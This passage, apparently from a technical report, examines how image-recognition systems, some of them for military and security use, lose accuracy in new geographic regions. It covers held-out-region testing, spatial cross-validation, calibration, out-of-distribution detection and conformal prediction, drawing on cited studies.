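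Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, built a large dataset called DSGR to compare generalisation methods on satellite images from new regions. The recent methods all gave similarly weak results. Ordinary training, which only minimises the average loss, did better than even the most advanced of them when it started from CLIP.

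CLIP's success does not prove that it can handle places it has never seen. The web images it learned from may include satellite pictures of the regions that the benchmark excludes, so wider coverage could explain the improvement.

Simply combining more datasets is not a reliable substitute for local data. In *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that merging driving datasets drastically reduced the performance of camera-based car detectors, which they attribute to differences in sensor setup.

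Crasto and Rolf had more success by giving the model each image's location. Their method turns latitude and longitude into a list of numbers, which the model combines with the image's features to choose a label. During training, a small extra network has to predict the region from that list, which encourages the model to represent similar places in similar ways without treating a continent as uniform.

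They tested the method on the Functional Map of the World, a satellite dataset. An older network had reached 32.3% accuracy in its worst region. Ordinary training that started from a large CLIP model raised worst-region accuracy to 47.6%, and the best version of their method raised it to 55.8%, with almost no change in average accuracy. The stronger starting model therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the location method does. Adding coordinates without the region-prediction step gave up to 54.1%.

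The best version also varied by task. The one that scored 55.8% on satellite images scored only 55.1% on wildlife photographs from its worst type of habitat, where another version reached 71.1%. Developers would need labelled data from the difficult regions to know which version to use. Crasto and Rolf also assume that every region is present in the training data, in different proportions. Their results are good evidence that a system can improve in regions with little training data, but they do not cover regions with none.

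### Why unlabelled data cannot repair concept shift

Unlabelled images show which inputs occur in a region, but not the correct labels for them there. If cameras in two districts record identical footage, but the correct labels differ for 10% of the scenes, an adaptation method that receives only the footage will produce the same model for both districts. That model will mislabel each of those scenes in at least one district, so its error rates in the two districts must add up to at least 10%, however much footage the method receives.

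Self-training can make the problem worse. If a model is 95% confident that a wedding with armed guests is a threat, the training program will keep that label and train the model to repeat it.

The car study shows that even a little information about the correct labels can help. The labels in this task are boxes around cars, and the same points from the back of a car need a longer box in the United States than in Germany, which is a mild form of concept shift. The average car size corrected much of the error because it describes these boxes.

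| Method | Local data needed | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled images | Yes | Yes, if the sample reflects local proportions | Yes, if the labellers know the local meanings |
| Unsupervised adaptation | Unlabelled images | Sometimes | Only with a suitable correction | No |
| Domain generalisation | None | Only if the training regions vary in similar ways | Not reliably | Only for differences already labelled in the training regions |

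The last entry depends on telling the model which region it is in. The model can then learn that a metal roof indicates wealth in one country and poverty in another, but it needs labelled examples from both. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proposes a training method that uses this kind of information. The method usually helped in image tests, but the gain was marginal for the largest pretrained models. Those tests used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and an object has the same label in all of them, so the results reveal little about features whose meaning changes between regions.

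### Synthetic images and larger pretrained models

Developers can use synthetic images, made with a simulator or an image generator, to show objects in places where nobody has photographed them. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) cites a study in which adding many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a few real ones improved detection. Image generators have also helped when developers had only a few real examples.

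Synthetic data can bring large gains where real data are scarce. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) reports improvements of up to 177% in mean average precision over real data alone, across four tasks. A 177% improvement would raise a score of 10 to 27.7. Variety mattered most, and the gains kept growing as the researchers added more images with more varied descriptions and layouts. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) cautions that more images do not necessarily improve accuracy, because generators can introduce artefacts. Both findings make sense if additional images help only when they add realistic variety.

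Synthetic data could be particularly useful against shortcuts. A developer could put every type of vehicle in every landscape, so that desert no longer predicts a truck. The developer also knows which pixels belong to the object, and the 2026 method uses this to discourage the model from relying on the background. But hiding the background recovered only a small part of the loss in the radar experiments, so reducing the model's reliance on it would probably not be enough on its own.

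An image generator's training data also covers some regions better than others. The repetitive, dilapidated Indian cars that Stable Diffusion produced would be poor training data for a detector in India. Simulators depend less on web photographs, but someone has to know which local vehicles to model. Similarly, a developer can generate any number of scenes of weddings where people carry weapons, but must first know that such weddings occur and what they look like. None of these synthetic-data results measures how well a system works after moving to a new region.

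Larger pretrained models bring clearer benefits, as the satellite results with CLIP show. But they still lost accuracy in the GeoNet tests and in Doerksen and Kerner's 2026 benchmark, so local data is still needed. A developer could reasonably start from a strong pretrained model and spend the available money on a small, varied set of local labels.

### The privacy cost of representative data

How much developers need to know about local people depends on what they are trying to fix. Wang and colleagues suggest taking average car sizes from vehicle offices or sales websites, which involves recording no one. A land-cover system needs images of the ground. A face matcher generally needs several photographs of each person in its training data, and behaviour recognition may require knowing why people gathered and how they are related. Concept shift, which unlabelled data cannot fix, can therefore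 require the most intrusive data collection.

Local data is harder to collect when the behaviour of interest is rare. If one clip in 10,000 shows it, finding 100 examples takes about a million clips. At 15 seconds each, that is more than 4,000 hours of footage, nearly all of it showing people in their everyday lives.

A good argument for collecting the data anyway is that people left out of it may face more false matches or mistaken alarms. Being left out does not protect them if the police still use the system on them. But better data can also make the same people easier to track, and a government can later use an archive of training photographs to identify them. Whether the benefits outweigh these risks depends on who controls the system and whether people can refuse to take part. The GeoDE researchers could pay volunteers to photograph their own household objects. CloudWalk's agreement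 with Zimbabwe raised the possibility that the company would train on voters' photographs, which people had provided for another purpose.

Developers can make data collection less intrusive by using published statistics where these are enough, paying volunteers, and deleting recordings after training. Such precautions can also limit what the system learns. Blurring faces, as in the AViD dataset, protects people's identities but hides their expressions. Volunteers can act out a greeting or a surrender, but staged scenes may leave out the variations that confuse a system in real use.

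## Testing on regions left out of training

Adaptation rarely closes the gap between regions fully, so developers need to measure the remaining gap before they deploy a system. The usual random test set measures it poorly. In a held-out-region test, developers train the system without any data from one region, then test it on labelled data from that region.

### Why random test sets hide regional failure

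Suppose a drone films a valley, and its operators cut the images into square tiles, putting a random 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set. Most test tiles have eight neighbours, and the chance that none of the eight is in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Nearly every test tile therefore borders a training tile with similar soil and vegetation, filmed by the same camera in the same season, so a system can do well on this test by learning features specific to that valley.

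*Spatial dependence between training and test sets* (Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme example of this dependence from a 2017 contest to identify nine types of land cover in satellite images. The winner predicted each pixel's label from the labels of nearby pixels, using only coordinates and no image data, and achieved F-scores of 0.90 to 0.98. The method would be useless in a country with no labelled pixels nearby.

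A model can also infer location without being given coordinates. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that predicted the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite, climate and terrain data. On random test sites, the model explained 53% of the variation in mass, and a model given only coordinates did about as well. When whole clusters of sites were held out of training, the first model explained 14%, and it explained almost nothing at places more than 100 km from the nearest training site. The satellite, climate and terrain data were enough to predict a site's position with a typical error of about 25 km, and position helps predict mass because neighbouring forests have similar mass.

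Image recognition has the same problem. Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, trained neural networks to outline ten tree species in drone images from Germany's Black Forest. They tested each network on random tiles from its training sites and on tiles from seven other sites. Testing on the random tiles overstated the score by 14.6% for networks trained on 40 sites and by 27.9% for those trained on 10. All the sites were in one forest region, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the loss would be in another country.

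In NAVSIMv1, a common test for self-driving systems, 89.6% of the test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) split the data again so that the training and test places hardly overlapped. They trained a second version of each model on the new split and compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. On a 100-point scale, the three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without training scenes from the same places. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

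One of the models, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere. The original versions also drew roads outside the cameras' view, which is strong evidence that they had memorised places.

A camera-only model called LTF lost 3.8 points when Poh and colleagues compared both versions on the same scenes, but seemed to lose only 0.3 when they scored each version on its own test set. The two test sets contained different mixtures of cities and situations, which probably hid most of the loss.

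The effect can be much larger in systems that map roads. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that the best camera-based system's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 when the training and test places no longer overlapped. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports a score of 84.4 with overlapping places and 54.7 without. Its system also receives an aerial photograph of each place, and where places overlap, it gets the same photograph in training and testing.

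Random splits do not always give a model a higher score than splits that keep each scene together. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), they did so in 20 of 30 repetitions.

### The procedure

A held-out-region test has six steps:

1. Write down where, when and with which sensor the system will operate. Choose held-out regions that differ from the training regions about as much as the deployment region does.
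2. Assign each image to a region by where the camera was. Keep every flight, drive or fixed camera in one piece, and discard images close to the boundaries between regions.
3. Remove one region completely. Do not use its images for training, for choosing settings or for deciding when to stop training.
4. Train on the remaining regions, and set the alarm threshold with images from those regions.
5. Run the system on the held-out region, and count missed targets and false alarms separately.
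6. Put that region back, remove the next one and train again from the start.

If the regions are countries, this is a leave-one-country-out test. With 20 countries, it requires 20 training runs, which can take a lot of compute for a large model. Holding out a few groups of countries instead requires fewer runs.

Each run produces a different model, so the results apply to the training method rather than the finished product, which developers usually train on all their data. An army that buys a finished product cannot retrain it, so testing it requires new labelled images from places that the developer can confirm were not in the training data.

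Developers who started from a pre-trained model such as CLIP may not know whether its training data covered the test regions. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) recommends documenting whether the pre-training data include any of the test locations.

### Worst-region accuracy

Worst-region accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the tested regions:

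worst-region accuracy = smallest value, over all regions, of (correct answers in region / test images in region)

The invented figures below show why developers should report it beside the average.

| Held-out region | Test images | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 5,000 | 95% | 91% |
| Coast | 3,000 | 94% | 90% |
| Highlands | 1,500 | 90% | 89% |
| Desert | 500 | 48% | 86% |
| Average over all images | 10,000 | 91.6% | 90.2% |
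| Worst-region accuracy | | 48% | 86% |

System A has the better average because only 5% of the images come from the desert. An army deploying to a desert should choose System B.

A model's performance can vary widely between held-out regions. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) held out each province of Sri Lanka in turn and measured recall, the share of the poorest areas that a model found. Recall was 94.4% in Western Province and 46.1% in Northern Province. A random split gave 87.0%. A stricter split, which kept the areas of each district division together, gave 82.9%, still far above the result for Northern Province.

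The worst regional score is the one most affected by bad luck. If a system is 90% accurate in each of 20 regions and developers test it on 30 independent images per region, there is a 78% chance that at least one region will score 80% or lower. A report should therefore give the number of independent test scenes in each region, and developers should collect more data from the lowest-scoring region before concluding that the system fails there.

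### Results from held-out countries

In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained simple models to predict the locations of solar farms from satellite embeddings, the lists of numbers that large pre-trained models produce from satellite data. They used embeddings of 284 farms in eight European countries and tested the models on each country after leaving it out of training. With embeddings from a model called AlphaEarth, predictions were off by an average of 157 to 189 km for the United Kingdom and 884 to 1,515 km for Romania, depending on the prediction method. These errors are distances on the ground and don't measure how well a model recognizes solar farms.

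The Romanian and Portuguese results each come from only two farms. Spain has 231 of the farms, so holding it out leaves only 53 for training. A poor result for Spain could therefore reflect the loss of training data as well as the move to a new country. Spain also dominates the averages. In a separate test that held out groups of nearby farms, AlphaEarth's error averaged 180 km across all farms, but 333 km when each country counted equally.

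Solar panels look much the same everywhere, but their embeddings still contained a good deal of information about location. A recognition system built on such embeddings could use location as a shortcut, although Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

Testing on another continent can also change which model performs best. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (Iqbal, Wongso and Salim, 2026) compared four models that turn satellite images into features. A second network, trained on data from US counties, used these features to predict how many people commute between areas. The score is the overlap between predicted and real commuter flows, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The figures below are averages over runs with different amounts of census data.

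| Image model | US counties | UK districts | 14 cities worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP | 0.598 | 0.349 | 0.122 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.568 | 0.455 | 0.111 |
| SatCLIP | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.104 |
| DINOv3 | 0.509 | 0.329 | 0.022 |

The American test counties were a random tenth of the total. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen RemoteCLIP, which learned from satellite images and captions, but it came third in the UK. Iqbal and colleagues recommend using no census data for the UK, and in that setting AlphaEarth scored 0.515, SatCLIP 0.513 and RemoteCLIP 0.388.

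The raw drop between countries is harder to interpret, because the commuter records came from different years and used different methods and zones. But all four models were tested on the same British records, so these differences cannot easily explain the change in ranking. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that RemoteCLIP learned patterns specific to American suburbs, but they did not test this. None of the models was useful in the 14 cities. All scored well below 0.32, which a classical formula based on population and distance achieves on comparable American data.

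Holding out regions does not always change how models rank. The four driving models kept the same order on both splits, although the gaps between their scores changed. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), the top two models swapped places between a random split and one that held out blocks of images. Their scores on the held-out blocks differed by only 0.004, too little to say which was better.

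### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts and test a model on each part in turn after training it on the others. They can form the parts at random or, in spatial cross-validation, keep the test data at a distance from the training data. Environmental scientists disagree about which method is right.

Ploton and colleagues argue that random cross-validation is invalid for data in which nearby observations resemble each other, because they regard observations close to the training data as near-copies rather than new evidence. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) supports spatial cross-validation with simulations in which spatial methods gave better estimates overall than random assignment.

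Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reply in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial cross-validation exaggerates a map's error because it tests only on places far from the training points. Someone who maps a forest wants the average error over the whole map, including the many places close to a training point.

Researchers tested random and spatial cross-validation using an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon, which they treated as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 training points, built a new map, and compared its actual error with the error each method estimated. When the points were spread evenly or randomly, random cross-validation was nearly right and spatial cross-validation overestimated the error. When the points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, because every test point had training points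 nearby while most of the map did not.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. Researchers choose test locations at random from the whole area where they will use the map, with a known chance of choosing each one. The accuracy estimate is then unbiased even if some test locations are close to training points.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which they applied the model to an entirely new area. In that case, even spatial cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy. They argue that most real projects fall between filling gaps in a well-covered area and moving to a new one. They propose matching the test distances to the distances on the map. If a typical place on the map is 40 km from the nearest training point, the test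 points should also be about 40 km from the training data.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions. The table pairs common questions with suitable tests. The last column shows how many of 137 studies of floods, fires and other hazards used each split for their main results, according to Farajpoor and Narimani. Some used more than one.

| Deployment question | Suitable test | Studies |
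|---|---|---|
| How well does it work across the area the training data cover evenly? | Random split | 48 |
| How well does it fill the gaps between surveyed places? | Spatial blocks, at matching distances | 7 |
| Will it work in a new region? | Held-out region | 25 |
| Will it work next season or next year? | Held-out period | 27 |
| Will it work in a new disaster? | Held-out event | 31 |
| Will it work with a new camera or satellite? | Held-out sensor | 2 |

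The case against spatial splits is good for a police force that already has labelled images from cameras all over its city. It is much weaker for an army that moves a detector to another continent, where every scene is far from the training data. The greater risk for the army is that even a test on held-out regions will be too optimistic, because the deployment region may differ from the training regions more than any held-out region did. A probability sample of images from the deployment region would be the best test, but it requires access to the region and people who can label the images correctly.

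### How many independent trials a test needs

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring this chance below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials without a failure. For 1%, they need 299. If one trial fails, the requirements rise to 93 and 473. Testers should decide in advance how many failures they will allow, rather than continue after a failure until the results look good.

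Testing for false alarms requires more scenes because most scenes contain no target. To show that a system raises a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 empty scenes, testers must run it on 2,995 such scenes without an alarm.

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, which may look like enough to establish a 1% failure rate. But if the system recognises a truck in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, since the truck, the light and the background have hardly changed. The clip is closer to one trial than to 300. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

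effective trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same video. Ten videos of 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 20 independent trials, not 3,000.

Even separate videos are not independent if they all show the same road on the same morning. Good studies allow for this in their margins of error. Poh and colleagues estimated theirs by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random instead of single scenes.

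Suppose testers choose 20 countries at random from a large number and the system passes in all of them. At 95% confidence, it could still fail in up to 14% of countries. A thousand more videos from the same 20 countries would not reduce that figure.

### Reporting results for security use

A single accuracy figure for a country is of little use to the people who will rely on the system. They need results for each type of terrain, each season, and the angles and heights at which the sensor will be used. The results should also distinguish local vehicles from imported ones and cover local clothing, since a detector may easily find soldiers in uniform but miss fighters in local dress.

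Testers should combine these categories where a shortcut is likely, for example by reporting results for tanks in deserts. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four terrains, two seasons and three viewing angles make 24 combinations, which at 59 trials each require 1,416 independent scenes with a target. Most projects will have to choose the combinations that matter most for the deployment and state which ones they did not test.

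Testers should record civilian activities such as markets, funerals, hunting, harvests and armed celebrations, and report separately how often the system flags each as a threat. If the test footage contains no weddings, a low false alarm rate is not evidence that the system handles weddings correctly. People from the region should help choose the activities and label them.

Missed targets and false alarms need separate figures because they harm different people and can both get worse at once. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested a detector that looks for people in infrared drone images, with its threshold set to allow 0.1 false alarms per frame. On the dataset's published split, where some places appear in both training and testing, the detector found 32.7% of people and raised 0.11 false alarms per frame. When the test places were left out of training, it found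 12.3% and raised 0.18. The paper calls the comparison exploratory because the detector's developers had used some of the held-out images to choose part of the method.

A report should also say where the tests took place. Farajpoor and Narimani consider the test locations and environmental conditions more informative than a world map of data coverage, which can mix training sites with test sites. For a security system, the useful details are the location and date of each recording, the sensor, the number of independent scenes and the distance to the nearest training site. An army may not want to publish these details, because they would show an enemy where its detector is untested, but it can give them to its own commanders and independent reviewers.

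## Judging a new region without labelled local data

An army can often film a deployment region long before it has anyone who can identify what the footage shows, so it has plenty of unlabelled images but cannot run a labelled test there. Several tools for estimating how well a system will perform in the new region combine labelled data from the training region with whatever is available from the new one. The one that needs the least extra work uses the confidence score the system already produces for each answer.

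### The system's own confidence

A system is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure how far a system falls short of this, testers sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

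Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 90% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Testers need correct labels for this calculation, so they can do it in the training region but not in the new one.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force disclosed a test in which an experimental recognition program was badly calibrated. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at an angle. The testers then switched to another sensor and had the program search for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.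 The test changed the sensor and the viewing angle, not the region, so it shows how overconfident a recogniser can be in unfamiliar conditions, but not how often this happens when a recogniser is used in another country.

More systematic evidence comes from satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested classifiers built on 16 image networks and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Calibration error averaged below 0.04 on clean images but was between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, and almost every network was overconfident. Low accuracy was to be expected at the heaviest setting, which covered the whole image, but confidence should have fallen with accuracy and did not.

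Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for "truck" and "bus" are 4 and 1, the network assigns "truck" a probability of 95%. With T = 2, that probability falls to 82%. Lehmann and colleagues chose T using 400 clean images, much as a developer without local labels would have to, and the correction was not enough to offset the effect of cloud. Averaging five classifiers did not solve the problem either. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

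Passing the least confident answers to a human is another common safeguard, but it cannot catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. Buyers also have little information for comparing products. Of 152 papers on foundation models for satellite data, none reported a measure of calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. The networks that were best calibrated on clean images were often not the best calibrated under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). The cloud was added artificially to images of the same places, so the size of the calibration error after a real move to a new region could be quite different.

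### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can decline to answer. The simplest kind flags an image x if

highest probability the system gives to any label for x < t

where t is a threshold chosen on familiar images. If t is 0.6 and the system's best guess is "truck" with a probability of 0.4, the detector flags the image. This method inherits the problem of overconfidence, because a system that is 90% sure of its wrong answers will not trigger it.

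Other detectors examine the features inside the network. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) presents one for satellite images, called TARDIS. It mixes training images with unlabelled images from elsewhere and groups those with similar features. In its global trial, if training images made up less than 10% of a group, TARDIS treated the other images in the group as unfamiliar. A separate classifier then learns to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, so that it can judge new images quickly.

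Ekim and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a network trained on western Europe, the detector scored 0.89 on images of eastern Europe. The researchers also removed one type of land use at a time from the training data. The detector scored 1 for the sea but only 0.56 for highways, possibly because highways run through fields and towns like those in the training data. A new type of vehicle in familiar terrain could be just as hard to flag.

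TARDIS was then tried worldwide with a model that outlines farm fields. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts, such as the Sahara and inner Australia, and polar regions. This is plausible, since the training data came mainly from farmland, but there were no labels to show whether the model was wrong in the flagged places. In the Sahara, for example, the model could be right by finding no fields. The main advantage of TARDIS is its speed, since one graphics processor could screen mainland Africa in under four hours.

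*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that many of these methods measure whether an input produces unusual features or low confidence, not whether it comes from another distribution. If a network trained in Germany produces much the same features for an African minibus as for a German van, the minibus will not appear unusual. A more accurate network does not reliably improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network using 21 detection methods and found that detection improved and then worsened as accuracy increased.

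### The dissimilarity index and area of applicability

Environmental scientists who map forests or soils have a similar problem, because their field samples rarely cover the whole map. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the places where a model's test results should still apply. It works with measured variables, such as temperature and rainfall. Each variable is first put on a common scale and multiplied by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an irrelevant variable hardly counts. The dissimilarity index of a new place is then

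DI = distance to the nearest training example / average distance between training examples

These distances are between sets of measurements, not locations on the ground. In the paper's example, the new place is 2.46 from its nearest training example, and training examples are 2.29 apart on average, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The new place therefore differs more from its closest match than training examples differ from each other on average.

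The area of applicability is all the places whose index is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the method calculates the same index for every training example, using only examples outside its cross-validation group. The 2020 version uses the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for testing spatial models, the version published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If a quarter of the training values were below 0.1 and a quarter above 0.3, the 2021 threshold would be 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

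Meyer and Pebesma checked the method with 972 simulations on a map of Europe. Inside the area of applicability, the model's error matched its cross-validation error on average. In one detailed case, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the model's error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. But each simulation used one formula for the whole continent to calculate the true values from climate variables, so the same climate always gave the same value and concept shift could not occur. The simulations therefore show that the method works when only the inputs change.

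A place can also fall inside the area because of a single odd training example. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training examples lie within the threshold distance, which would expose such a case. The method is harder to apply to image recognition because a network works from pixels rather than a short list of measurements. Developers can instead calculate distances between the network's features, but these may not reflect the differences that matter, as with the minibus.

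### Distances between whole regions

Before choosing where to deploy a system, or which existing dataset to train it on, planners may want one figure for how different two regions are. Optimal transport provides one, the lowest total cost of turning one region's data into the other's:

distance = smallest possible total of (share of data moved × cost of moving it)

Suppose 70% of the training images show farmland and 30% show desert, while the deployment region has 20% farmland and 80% desert. Half of the training data would have to move from farmland to desert to match the region. If the dissimilarity between farmland and desert is 0.6, the distance between the training data and the region is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If that half moved to grassland instead, the distance would be smaller, because grassland looks more like farmland. Their dissimilarity might be only 0.1, which would give a distance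 of 0.05.

In *OT on the Map*, Zhang and colleagues calculated the transport distance from differences between images, between locations, or a mixture of both. They measured location either as distance on the ground or as a list of numbers from GeoCLIP, a network that learned what places tend to look like from geotagged photographs. For many pairs of countries, they compared the transport distance with the accuracy a model lost when it was trained in one country and used in the other. The table shows the strength of the rank correlation, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by distance also ranked them correctly by accuracy loss.

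| Basis of the distance | Flickr photographs | Satellite images | GeoDE objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Images and GeoCLIP location | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Distance on the ground | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The GeoCLIP version needs only coordinates, so an army could use it before it has any pictures of the region. It predicted accuracy loss fairly well for Flickr photographs and satellite images but poorly for the everyday objects in GeoDE, where none of the distances explained even a fifth of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also mapped each country's distance from a chosen one. Their map for the United States suggests that an American model should transfer well to Canada and Australia.

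Transport distances rank regions but do not give an accuracy figure. To convert a distance of 0.3 into an expected loss of accuracy, developers need labelled results from other pairs of regions, and the relationship may not hold for the new pair. The distance is also the same in both directions, even though a model may lose more accuracy moving one way than the other. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, found substantial asymmetry when they moved commuting models between American states and counties.

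The study used two other measures that need no labels. One is how much the value of a variable, such as population density, reveals about which region it came from. The other is the change in how strongly neighbouring places resemble each other. Both were associated with how well the models transferred, and each added information that the other lacked. But they capture only covariate shift, a change in the inputs, because the correct answers in a new region are unknown.

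### Predicting accuracy abroad from accuracy at home

A user who must decide whether a detector is good enough needs an estimate of its accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a surprisingly regular pattern that could provide one. They plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, after stretching both scales with a standard statistical function, Φ⁻¹. The points often fell close to a straight line:

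Φ⁻¹(accuracy abroad) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

For example, if a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model with 84% accuracy at home would have 69% abroad, and one with 93% at home would have 84% abroad. For 162 models tested on the Functional Map of the World, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on newer images from the worst region.

Fitting the line takes labelled data from the new region, which the user lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoided this problem for neural networks by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one, so developers can estimate a and b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy.

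A different method, average thresholded confidence, needs only one model. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold at home so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy there. Then

predicted accuracy abroad = share of unlabelled local images with confidence above the threshold

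"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" describes a way to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled images from its confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled home images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If a model is right on 90% of home images, and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 60% of the images from the new region exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 60%. In the paper's tests, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

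The predictions can still fail without warning. In a task of recognising tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no reliable linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Average thresholded confidence would probably have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the Air Force recogniser, whose confidence stayed high while its accuracy collapsed. Agreement between two networks can also overestimate accuracy if both have learned the same shortcut and make the same mistakes.

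*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such prediction methods, found that they fail on data where some feature is strongly but misleadingly linked to the label. The methods worked much better on other data that the researchers had divided into groups without such a link. The background in radar images of vehicles is this kind of feature, so the predictions are least trustworthy for systems that have learned to rely on it.

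### Conformal prediction sets

Instead of one label, a system can return a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee. Developers set aside n labelled images and calculate a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct label. They arrange the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they can accept. If that score is q, then

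prediction set for image x = all labels y with score(x, y) ≤ q

With 99 images and an acceptable error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An image rated 55% truck, 30% bus and 15% car then gets the set "truck or bus".

Over many images, at least 90% of such sets will contain the correct label, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the 99 labelled ones. In another region, the model may often give the correct label a probability below 0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds. If only the inputs have changed, reweighting the labelled images can restore the guarantee, but the weights are hard to estimate for complex data such as images.

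*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) offers a correction for users who have labelled data from several places. For each new input, the method finds the source with the most similar examples and calculates q from that source alone, giving more weight to the examples closest to the input. An army with labelled images from a desert and a forest would use the desert images to judge a new desert scene. The new region need not be a mixture of the old ones. The guarantee is approximate, and it assumes that at least one source covers each kind of input and that the correct label for a given input is the same everywhere.

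A valid guarantee can hide serious failures because it applies only to the average. If tanks appear in 5% of images, a system could leave "tank" out of every prediction set that should include it and still meet a 90% target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, including some on action recognition, in which good average results concealed severe failures on individual classes.

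### Matching land cover at home

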